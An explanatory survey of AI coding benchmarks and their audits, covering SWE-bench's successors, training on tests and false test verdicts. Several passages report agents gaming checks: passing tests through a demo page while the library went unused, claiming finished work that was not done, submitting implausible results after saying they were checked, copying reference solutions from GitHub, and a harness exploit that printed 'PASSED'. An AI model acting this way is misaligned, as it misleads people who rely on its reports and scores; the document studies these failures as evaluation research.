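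None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty showed a detectable difference. The systems in a pair may still differ, but 500 tasks are too few to show which is better. Entries further apart in the ranking are easier to distinguish. Of all 435 possible pairs in the top thirty, 194 showed a detectable difference, though only 41 did after correcting for the number of tests. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the ranking with two or three broad tiers, depending on whether one applies that correction.

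The top ten systems are hard to separate partly because they succeed on the same tasks. All ten resolved the same 285 and failed the same 51, which leaves 164 that could distinguish any of them. At least some of the 51 failures reflect difficulty rather than broken tasks, since the 2024 reviewers had expected a third of those tasks to take more than an hour, compared with 9% of the whole benchmark. Claude Opus 5 fails only about 20 tasks per run, so it must resolve at least 31 of the 51 in a typical run.

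Leaving out the tasks that every system resolves would spread out the scores without making the ranking more certain. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks on which the top twenty systems differed, the spread of scores in the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. They still could not statistically separate any neighbouring pair, because McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which the two systems differ. Adding more tasks of the same kind would eventually help, but separating a typical pair among the leaders would take about 26,000. About 900 would be enough if one system resolved 60% of the tasks on which the two differed, instead of roughly half.

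## What did later benchmarks take from the design?

SWE-bench Verified can no longer distinguish between the best systems, but most of the coding benchmarks AI companies now report use its design or a variation of it. The design has five parts: tasks taken from work people did, a frozen copy of the software they worked on, a hidden check that runs the result, a reference solution showing that the task can be done, and an automatic verdict of pass or fail. None of these requires Python or a bug report, so later benchmark builders could keep the parts that suited them and replace the others.

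### Why the design appealed to benchmark builders

Public repositories contain far more finished work than researchers could write as exam questions. Jimenez and colleagues pointed out that their collection process would run on any Python repository with little human help, so researchers could keep adding tasks, including ones created after a model was trained.

Hidden tests remove the need for human graders. They also allow systems to use any method, because the harness runs only the finished code. The same 2,294 tasks could therefore test both a model that replied once to a long prompt in 2023 and an agent that ran its own commands a few months later.

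The reference solution guards against impossible tasks, since a human fix that passes every test in the frozen environment shows that at least one passing answer exists. That answer may still be one that nobody could work out from the issue, like the exact wording of the scikit-learn warning.

Building the frozen environment takes the most work. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) extended the benchmark to JavaScript, the main language of interactive web pages. Getting old versions to run took an average of ten hours per project, and even then only 679 of the 1,478 candidate tasks could be installed and tested.

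Pass-or-fail results are easy to average and compare, but they explain very little. Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe a common trap in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. Developers improving a scaffold run a benchmark, see the score move by a few points, and "have no idea why it changed".

The main successors kept different parts of the design:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent has to do | What checks the result | Result for one task |
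|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (2023) | 2,294 | Resolve an issue in a Python project | The project's tests | Pass or fail |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (2024) | 619 | Resolve an issue involving images in a JavaScript project | The project's tests, some of which compare screenshots | Pass or fail |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (2025) | 300 | Resolve an issue in one of nine other languages | The project's tests | Pass or fail |
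| SWE-bench Pro (2025) | 1,865 | Make a larger change from a rewritten description | The project's tests, after human review | Pass or fail |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (2026) | 66 | Complete a job on the command line | Tests written for the task | Pass or fail |
| FrontierSWE v2 (2026) | 34 | Complete a technical project in up to 20 hours | Automated checks | 0 to 100% |
| Vibe Code Bench (2026) | 100 | Build a web application from a description | An AI agent using the application in a browser | Share of workflows that pass |

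### Other languages, pictures and larger changes

SWE-bench Multimodal changed the design the least. Its tasks come from 17 JavaScript libraries for things such as diagrams, maps and page layouts. Each task has a picture or video in its issue or tests. Human annotators judged the images necessary in 83.5% of the tasks with images in the issue. In 69 tasks, the tests draw the page and compare it with a stored screenshot, pixel by pixel. This catches visual faults that an ordinary unit test would miss, but it could also fail a good fix that draws something slightly differently.

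The team also tried to move four leading open-source systems over from SWE-bench. Agentless resolved none of the practice tasks until the researchers wrote it a new tool for reading JavaScript. They left out AutoCodeRover, which depended on Python analysis and on knowledge of the particular repositories in SWE-bench, and a third system that would have needed similar rebuilding. SWE-agent, which mostly just gives the model commands to use, resolved 12% of the tasks, twice as many as the next best system. Developers had evidently been fitting their systems to SWE-bench, so some of the apparent progress in software engineering was specific to its 12 Python projects.

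*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench Multilingual, which applies the original method to 42 repositories. Other teams made their own versions, such as Multi-SWE-bench, which has 1,632 tasks in seven languages.

SWE-bench Pro changed the design more. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) wanted tasks that would take a professional hours or days, so they excluded changes of ten lines or fewer. The reference patches average 107 lines across 4.1 files. The team also aimed for 50 to 100 tasks per repository, so that no single project would dominate the score the way Django does in Verified.

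The tasks come from 41 repositories in three groups:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, which anyone can download.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, keeps these private so that it can later check whether developers have tuned their systems to the public tasks.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private repositories that the company bought from startups. It publishes scores on these tasks but not the code.

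All the open-source projects use licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. The licences make such training legally riskier, but companies can still do it.

SWE-bench Pro's pipeline looks for consecutive saved versions of a project where the later one solves a problem, so a task does not need a linked issue. Human writers then write a problem statement from any existing discussion and add a list of requirements. If the tests call a function or class by name, the task description gives that name. This lets Pro keep many of the tasks that add new features, which SWE-bench had to leave out.

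The drawback is that the agent learns much of what the grader will check, because the writers base the requirements partly on the tests. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their results measure how well models carry out a clearly described change, not how well they resolve ambiguity. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, so the extra writing did not make the tests reliable.

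In the 2025 results, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of the public tasks but only 9.1% of the commercial ones, while GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of business software. The models may also have been trained on the public projects, and these scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

All of these benchmarks still need a fail-to-pass test, which rules out work that only reorganises code. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes SWE-bench ProMax, which covers that work with 170 tasks that experts selected from real changes in seven languages.

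### A task without an issue or a pull request

Terminal-Bench, released in May 2025, does not use a repository's history. Its tasks are jobs on the command line, where a user controls a computer by typing instructions. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Terminal Bench*, people involved in the benchmark had earlier run a $1 million competition based on SWE-bench, and came to see fixing GitHub issues as a special case of a broader design, in which an agent could be given any job on a computer and tests could check the state in which it left the machine.

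Terminal-Bench's *Tutorial* builds a complete example task, which it describes as simpler than a real one should be. The agent has to create a pair of SSH keys, two matching files that let someone log in to another computer without typing that computer's password. The private file stays secret, and the public one goes on the other computer. The task's author writes four things.

The first is the instruction, which gives the names of the two files and asks for keys without password protection. Next comes a recipe for a container, in this case a standard Linux system with the key-making program already installed. The reference solution is one command:

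```
ssh-keygen -t rsa -f ~/.ssh/id_rsa -N ""
```

Finally, the author writes two tests. One checks that both files exist. The other checks that only the owner can read or change the private key, and that anyone can read the public key but only the owner can change it. The harness copies the tests into the container after the agent has finished, so the agent cannot read them while it works.

Tests written for a new task have no project history to validate them, so the task's author must check them another way. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for task reviewers, requires two trial runs. The tests must fail in the first, where nothing is done, and pass in the second, where a program runs the reference solution. If the task is to create key files, for example, the files are missing in the first run and present in the second. This is the same before-and-after comparison as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass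 tests, with an untouched container in place of the old code. The pass-to-pass tests have no ready-made equivalent, so the author must anticipate any damage an agent could do elsewhere on the machine and write tests for it.

The example also shows that tests can easily miss part of the instruction. Neither test checks for a password, so an agent that protected the private key with one would pass. An agent that made two empty files with the right names and permissions would also pass. A comment in the tutorial's code says, though, that a real task would have more tests, such as one for the files' format.

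Real Terminal-Bench tasks are harder. In one from the first release, the agent has to find two peaks in a spectrum, a record of how a material scatters light. It must write each peak's position, width, height and baseline to a file in a set format, which Epoch AI reproduces. The task is difficult because the data file gives wavelengths in nanometres, while scientists usually state peak positions in another unit. Terminal-Bench's launch announcement describes an agent that looked for the peaks at the usual numbers without converting units. The agent got negative heights and enormous widths, said it was checking whether the results made sense, and submitted them anyway.

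### Keeping Terminal-Bench's tasks working

Agents in Terminal-Bench can use the internet, so part of the environment is outside the container and changes over time. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) gives the example of a task to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against automated downloads, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Version 2.0 replaced the original tasks with 89 more carefully checked ones, but many of these had faults too.

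According to Terminal-Bench (2026), the team had to repair 28 of the benchmark's tasks the following May. Nine needed repair because something on the internet had changed. Eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that did not match their tests, including one that asked for a query in one database language but tested for one in another. After the repairs, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's own scaffold rose by 12.1%, although the model had not changed.

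Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in July 2026, had 74 new tasks, and the best model passed 34.4% of them. The tasks go well beyond code and include processing medical claims, designing a spring clip and harmonising music (Shaw, 2026). Before accepting a task, the team has an agent try to cheat on it. When an agent finishes a task, the harness moves the agent's files to a separate container for testing, which makes it harder to pass by tampering with the tests.

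Agents may still search the web, but they are instructed not to look for solutions to the task. Terminal-Bench's release announcement calls this "surprisingly effective". Version 4.0 nevertheless removed two tasks because their solutions had become public. It also removed two that the latest models always solved, two that models refused to attempt, and two with other problems.

Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show users what to do with old results. When the first number changes, users need to run the agents again. When the second changes, they only need to regrade the saved work, and when the third changes, the old scores still stand. Users lose the convenience of a fixed set of tasks, but a fixed set was never fully stable if part of its environment was on the internet.

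Unlike SWE-bench tasks, Terminal-Bench tasks also don't have to come from work that somebody needed. The Terminal-Bench guide asks contributors for realistic tasks, "ideally based on real problems you've encountered", but doesn't require that anyone merged or used the result. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in such benchmarks often differ from developers' ordinary work, so a high score may not mean that an agent does that work well.

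### Longer projects and whole applications

FrontierSWE kept SWE-bench's automatic checking but gives partial credit instead of a pass or fail. The 34 tasks in its September 2026 version include rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity, and training a model to forecast the weather. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, each attempt can last up to 20 hours and is scored from 0 to 100%. A system makes five attempts at each task, and the main score is the average over all attempts.

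Partial credit suits these tasks better than it suits SWE-bench's, because one weather model can be somewhat more accurate than another, while a small bug is usually either fixed or not. The attempts are also so long that running one model five times on each of 34 tasks could take up to 3,400 hours, and the result would still cover only a small number of tasks.

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent no starting code. The agent gets a description of an app, such as one for reserving parking spaces, and up to five hours to build it. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI system write it. GPT-5 drafted the descriptions from sources like startup ideas and common business needs, and two product managers edited each one. The paper's account of the process mentions no reference applications. Instead,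 reviewers read every test step to make sure the description covers it, which is weaker evidence that a task is possible than a solution that passes the tests.

Another AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, tests the finished application by opening it in a browser and following a script, called a workflow. For a social media site, the workflow might involve creating an account, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out. The benchmark has 964 workflows with 10,131 steps in total. Unit tests would not work well here, because they call parts of a program by name and each agent being tested organises its application differently.

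A workflow passes if at least 90% of its steps succeed. If f of its s steps fail, the condition is

(s − f) / s ≥ 0.9, or f ≤ s / 10

so a workflow with nine steps allows no failures and one with ten allows one. The average is about 10.5 steps. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and the benchmark's score is the average over the 50 applications in the test set. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 61.8%.

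Using a model as the tester brings back a problem that unit tests had avoided, because the choice of evaluator can change the scores considerably. When Tran and colleagues compared evaluators on the same steps, agreement between pairs ranged from 31.8% to 93.6%.

Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 are 2.8 points apart on SWE-bench but 42.7 points apart on Vibe Code Bench. Building an application probably exposes weaknesses that short bug fixes do not, but some of the gap may be because Opus 4.6 could view pages as images during the Vibe Code Bench test and MiniMax M2.5 could not.

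### The same tests as a training signal

Researchers can also use tasks with a working environment and automated tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a reward if the tests pass, and training makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. A simpler method is rejection sampling, in which researchers collect many attempts, discard those that fail the tests, and train a model to imitate the rest.

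In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the second method. They ran SWE-bench's scripts on other Python repositories and, after about 200 hours of manual work, got 2,438 tasks from 11 of them. They then trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 491 passing attempts at these tasks by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The open model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. They also trained a second model to predict which attempts would pass. When the second model picked the best of several attempts at each task, the score reached 32.0%.

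SWE-smith made such tasks much cheaper to create by first getting a current version of a project running and then adding bugs to it. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite functions, used a program to make changes such as deleting a condition, undid old pull requests, and combined several bugs into one. They kept a change only if it made at least one passing test fail. The original code served as the solution, and a language model wrote an issue describing the fault.

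This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. After training on 5,016 successful attempts, an open model improved from 6.8% to 40.2% on Verified. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a larger improvement, from 22.0% to 64.0%, using a big collection of real tasks.

It is less clear whether real tasks teach more than artificial ones. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* trained models on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith in the same way, and the models trained on SWE-smith scored slightly lower, even though it has many more tasks. Yang and colleagues had found SWE-smith clearly ahead when each collection supplied about 500 successful attempts, but their comparison is weaker because they used a different scaffold from Pan and colleagues. Within SWE-smith, models trained on undone pull requests scored 9.2%, compared with 8.8% for rewritten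 functions and 8.6% for automatic edits. Those differences are well within the margin of error.

Terminal-Bench's creators had training in mind from the start. Harbor, the software that has run the benchmark since version 2.0, can also collect attempts for training. Merrill and Shaw mention that companies selling training data had praised the quality of the tasks.

Developers now train models with the same kind of tests later used to grade them. Both SWE-Gym and SWE-smith leave out SWE-bench's 12 repositories, so their models cannot just learn the answers. But the models still practice the same form of task, with a written problem, a repository and tests to pass. If the only reward is for passing tests, a model gains nothing by writing clearer code or noticing that a request needs clarification. A higher score may then reflect real skill at fixing bugs but overstate how much the model has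 improved at the rest of a programmer's work.

### What do the current benchmarks claim to measure?

*Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, October 2026) examined nine benchmarks from the release reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A spelling test, for instance, may be accurate and fair but would have poor validity as a test of writing.

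The nine benchmarks included SWE-bench Multilingual, Multimodal and Pro, which appeared only in Anthropic's report, but not SWE-bench Verified. Only Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a set of newly written coding tasks, appeared in all three reports. The others were FrontierSWE, Vibe Code Bench, and two benchmarks that add judgements of code quality to their tests, FrontierCode and SWE-Atlas.

The researchers looked for a statement of the ability each benchmark was meant to measure and for the figures used to measure it. They left FrontierSWE out of this part because its announcement gave too little information. Seven of the remaining eight report a pass rate, the share of solutions that meet the benchmark's criteria. The eighth, Vibe Code Bench, reports the share of workflows that succeed.

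Only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual explicitly stated the ability they were meant to measure. For the other six, Berndt and colleagues had to infer it from the tasks. They labelled SWE-bench Pro's target "software development capability" because its creators say it captures the complexity of real software development. But its score only measures how well an agent can change a repository to match a description, as judged by tests. An agent could do that well without being able to work out what users need, plan a system or review someone else's code.

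The study is preliminary. One researcher read the papers and assigned the labels with help from a language model, and another reader might have chosen different labels. Berndt and colleagues stress that a missing definition does not make a benchmark invalid. Without a definition, though, readers have no stated target against which to judge whether the tasks cover enough.

The published task data also often makes it hard to break down an average score. Of the seven benchmarks whose data the researchers could examine, four gave the programming language of each task and only two gave any measure of difficulty. SWE-bench Pro just marks some tasks as hard, while Terminal-Bench estimates how long an expert would need.

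## Do the tests judge patches correctly?

Years before SWE-bench, researchers in automated program repair built programs that tried one edit after another on faulty code until its tests passed. By 2015 they had found that many of the resulting patches passed every test without repairing the fault. For example, if a test checks only that a program no longer crashes, a patch can pass it by deleting the line that crashes.

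A wrong or incomplete patch that passes the tests is a false acceptance. The opposite error is a false rejection, in which a correct patch fails, often because the tests require a detail that the issue never mentioned. False acceptances raise a score and false rejections lower it. Suppose a system writes a correct patch for a share c of the tasks. If the tests pass a share α of its wrong patches and fail a share β of its correct ones, then

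resolve rate = c × (1 − β) + (1 − c) × α

If the tests reject 10% of correct patches and accept 10% of wrong ones, a weak system that is right on 20% of the tasks scores 26% (0.18 + 0.08), and a strong system that is right on 90% scores 82% (0.81 + 0.01). The score is too high for the weak system and too low for the strong one, because the strong system writes few wrong patches that the tests could accept. Real error rates differ from task to task, but false rejection generally matters more as systems improve.

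### Wrong patches that pass

Early repair programs could run the tests without limit, and researchers came to describe the resulting patches as overfitting to the tests. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) believe they were the first to study this problem in language models that resolve issues. An agent on SWE-bench cannot see the tests that will grade its patch, which removes the easiest way to overfit to them.

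*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, compared agents with and without access to the tests. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, had to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, meaning code that other programs can reuse. The 222 tests operated the table on a demonstration page in a browser.

In six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In another 12 runs, they could run the tests and see which ones failed, but couldn't see the test code. One agent never ran them. The other 11 runs ended with 221 or 222 passes. In seven of these, however, the demonstration page had its own version of at least one feature, such as sorting, and the library's version was unused or missing. One agent reported that it had finished a set of table components,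 but it had put everything into a single 1,758-line file for the page.

Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing a library's column-resizing code with code that did nothing. In one of the seven runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a run whose page did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed. Agents on SWE-bench get no feedback from the benchmark's tests while they work, but models trained on similar tasks are rewarded for passing the tests.

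On SWE-bench itself, most false acceptances probably come from gaps in the tests. The harness skips many of a project's tests, so Wang, Pradel and Liu ran the whole test suites on patches that had passed, in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2026). Brand and Denain report that some of those patches had broken other parts of the program. Wang and colleagues also built PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which an agent's patch and the reference patch behave differently. Two correct fixes may differ in a case that the issue leaves open, so someone has to decide whether each difference is an error. Brand and Denain add that a new test would make the task harder, or even impossible, if only the reference patch could pass it.

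*SWE-Bench+*, a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, also found weak tests. It raised the same objection about leaked solutions that Brand and Denain rejected because suggested fixes are normal in real bug reports. Either way, the tests should pass a correct patch, even one copied from the issue. Copying may not always be enough, though, because in a SymPy task that Brand and Denain examined, the fix that the project merged differed slightly from the one suggested in the issue.

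The most direct way to measure false acceptance is to write better tests and grade the old patches again. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to add test cases to SWE-bench. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which had the same lead researcher, first added tests for code that the existing tests never reached, then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests that those patches would fail.

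The top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard had 11,041 passing patches in total. Under the new tests, 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The average across the 30 entries fell from 368 tasks solved (73.6%) to 295 (59.0%).

Yu and colleagues describe all the newly failing patches as wrong. That is true only if the added tests check only what a correct fix must do, and a language model can write a test that requires an unstated detail, just as a human contributor can. Some of the 2,184 patches may be correct. Even if a quarter of them were, about 15% of the accepted patches would still be wrong.

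No test can catch everything a reviewer would object to, such as code that is hard to read, so METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used reviews by project maintainers.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's February 2026 audit looked for the opposite error. OpenAI took the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

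| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

OpenAI calls tests of the first kind "narrow" and those of the second kind "wide". Its example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of programs. A user reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, which specify what kind of value a variable holds. The report included the label the user wanted in the diagram. The project's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import it by name.

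In the task pylint-4551, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A developer could easily put the same logic in an existing function or pick another name, and the diagrams would come out right. But Python would then fail to load the test file, and no tests would run. SWE-bench's original filter for missing names was supposed to remove tasks like this, but this one got past both that filter and the human review in 2024.

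The example of a wide test is sympy-18199. SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, but a user reported that the function missed it. For example, it did not return 0 when a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17.

The pull request that fixed the missing zero also resolved two other issues and made the function work when p is not a prime number. SWE-bench normally joins the texts of all the issues a pull request fixes, but this task includes only the one about the zero. The tests cover all three issues, so models in OpenAI's runs often fixed the missing zero correctly and then failed tests for changes the task hadn't described.

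The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI describes all 82 in its summary as having tests that reject correct patches, but puts seven of them in a miscellaneous group in its breakdown. Without those seven, 75 tasks remain, or 15% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not review 362 of the 500 tasks in this audit, but o3 solved them consistently, so few of them can have tests that reject most correct patches.

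Brand and Denain had put the error rate at only 5% to 10% in 2025. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best leaderboard entries had solved, reviewed 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks implied that about 6% of the benchmark was invalid. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the five entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it looked at more tasks and partly because its reviewers found faults in a larger share of them. If 35% of its 138 tasks had been faulty, that would have been 48 tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which is within Brand and Denain's range. Brand and Denain were probably not lenient, since they say they judged strictly to get an upper bound. OpenAI had more reviewers per task, and a task can look fair until several people have tried to think of other ways to solve it.

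A newer study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, found even more tasks with overly strict tests. It gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue and tests for all 500 tasks, but not the reference patch, and had them judge whether every reasonable correct fix would pass the fail-to-pass tests. A task counted as too strict only if both models rated it too strict. On a set of tasks whose quality was already known, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

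It flagged 117 tasks in Verified, or 23%. One concerns a Django date form that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returned the user's original entry, as the form already did with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

The researchers, Aggarwal and Hu, then checked the ratings by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks, changing only requirements that the issue left open. Each loosened test still had to fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. With the loosened tests, they regraded 2,186 patches from the top 30 leaderboard entries. These patches had originally failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% of them now passed.

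Weaker tests will always let some extra patches through, including wrong ones. To see how many, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference between 61% and 29% supports the ratings, though Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the judges and also edited the tests, so the two steps were not independent. Aggarwal and Hu treat their results as an upper limit. One loosened pylint test, for instance, would accept a made-up file location that contained the word "pylint".

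The loosened tests would add about 44 solved tasks (1,331 / 30) to the average entry in the top 30, and the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* would remove about 73. If both studies were completely right, and their top 30 entries were much the same, the average score would fall from 73.6% to about 68%. This estimate is rough, since some patches that pass the loosened tests might fail the stronger ones, but it shows that the average score could be only about six points too high even if the tests had misjudged well over 100 of an entry's 500 patches.

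### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, mainly because it had found less evidence that models had seen Pro's answers. It then also audited Pro's 731 public tasks, starting with an automated filter that examined the task descriptions, tests and model attempts and picked out 286.

OpenAI reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to the repository investigated each task several times by running tests and examining failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before reading the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter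 had not selected, so more tasks may be broken.

The faults included overly strict tests and missing requirements, as in Verified, and descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI also found tests that checked too little. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, while the pipeline did so in 4.1%. The AI agents may therefore have been better at noticing when tests rejected correct patches than when they accepted incorrect ones.

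OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in the same post, about five months after making it. It explained that open-source contributors write issues and tests for each other and settle many details in conversation, so the written description and the tests may not match. It now hopes experienced developers will write benchmarks specifically for testing models. Ganhotra (2026) objects in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks without listing the tasks it had judged broken. Without that list, other researchers cannot check the judgements or recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks.

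Datacurve separately reported that Pro's tests had 8% false positives (incorrect patches accepted) and 25% false negatives (correct patches rejected). It published these figures while launching DeepSWE, a competing benchmark, so it had a commercial interest in making Pro look unreliable.

It also matters what the percentages are shares of. If 25% of all correct patches failed, even a perfect system could score only 75%, but the best model had already reached 80.3%. That error rate therefore cannot apply to the best models. The figures could instead mean that 25% of failing results and 8% of passing results are wrong. On that reading, a model with a score of 80.3% has written correct patches for

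0.803 × 0.92 + 0.197 × 0.25 ≈ 0.79

or 79% of the tasks, which is almost the same as its score.

Scale AI released a repaired version of Pro in October 2026. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, describe how AI agents looked for faults and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours checking what they found. The team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which left 642:

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or removed | Usual effect |
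|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or container | 247 | Correct patches fail |
| Description leaves out something the tests require | 141 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Incomplete patches pass |
| Description gives away the fix or the tests | 22 | The task is easier than intended |
| Description contradicts the tests | 15 | Correct patches fail |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

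The total of 480 is far above OpenAI's count, but many of these changes were small. For 223 tasks, the team changed only the grading files, for instance to stop the harness from testing an entire repository and running out of memory.

In one task with a missing requirement, a system had to report the name of an application stored in a folder called "Sample.app". According to the description, it should use the folder's name, and two of the four systems Scale tried reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". In a task with weak tests, the system had to add a cache, which stores results so that a program can reuse them. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

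The original harness ran its tests in the same container the agent had used. Dan and colleagues found that an agent could therefore get full marks without changing the project's code, by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". The new version of the harness grades each patch in a fresh container.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, checked a rewritten description by writing a solution from it. Scale kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a better safeguard than asking reviewers whether a task looks fair, because it produces an independent fix.

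Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the repaired set, all but four tasks, so the tests can have rejected very few of its correct patches. Some of the high score may come from easier tasks, though, because the longer descriptions state the exact values and wording the tests check for.

### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of the tasks are broken

If every broken task were impossible, no model could have scored more than about 70% on the original Pro. Let s be the share of sound tasks that a model passes and b the share of broken ones. The score is then

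0.7 × s + 0.3 × b = 0.803

A model that passed every sound task would need to pass 34% of the broken ones. If it passed only 90% of the sound tasks, it would need to pass 58% of the broken ones.

This is partly because "broken" includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The engineers found that weak tests were the main problem in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the public set), and those faults raise the score.

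A strict test fails a patch only if it makes a different choice from the original contributor. Agents often make the same choice, perhaps because the surrounding code suggests a name or a format. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, the top 30 entries on Verified passed an average of 31% of the tasks that judges had flagged, compared with 88% of the other tasks. Nearly all of the top entries passed four of the flagged tasks, even though the tests for those tasks required choices that the issues had left open.

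A model may also have learned the answer in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in Verified that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible, apparently helped by details of the projects it had memorized.

An agent with internet access can look up a solution instead of remembering it. While repairing Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. The 114 lost passes are 15.6% of the public set, more than enough to take a model from 70% to 80%. They do not identify the model, so copying may not explain the 80.3%, but the finding shows that a model can score high on broken tasks without being unusually good at guessing.

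### Unstated names and the ranking

A test that requires a name missing from the task description is one of the easier faults to find automatically. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a program that lists every name, file path and fixed piece of text a test depends on and checks whether the description includes each one. In October 2026, Ding applied it to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark that grades agents on 98 milestones. In 25 of them, at least one test needed a name or path that the description didn't state and an agent could not reasonably work out.

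Ding found that parts of the projects with such a dependency on a hidden name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, while similar parts without one failed in 48.4%. Ding also took the reference solutions and removed one hidden name at a time. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests would no longer compile into a program that could run.

But the ranking of the agents stayed the same when Ding removed the affected tests, although scores within individual projects changed. The hidden names gave an advantage to agents that reproduced the original project's choices, but it was too small to change the order. A benchmark's scores can therefore be too low and still rank systems correctly, provided the faults affect all the systems to a similar degree.

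The ranking on SWE-bench Verified is less stable. When Aggarwal and Hu counted every patch that passed their loosened tests, 28 of the top 30 entries changed rank, by up to ten places. All 30 changed rank under the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS*. Liu and colleagues cite another audit in which removing flawed tasks changed the ranking and raised the average score by 9.9%. These results do not contradict Ding's. Neighbouring entries near the top of Verified were already too close to separate statistically, so almost any change to the tests would reorder them.

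One remedy is to tell the agent which names the tests need. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tried this on 68 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using versions without the extra requirements that Pro normally provides. Each agent received the names that the tests and the solution had in common, along with where each item belonged and what inputs it took. With this information, GPT 5.6 Luna solved 50 tasks instead of 38, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 20 instead of 7, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 10 instead of 2. The exact gains are uncertain because each agent attempted each task only once.

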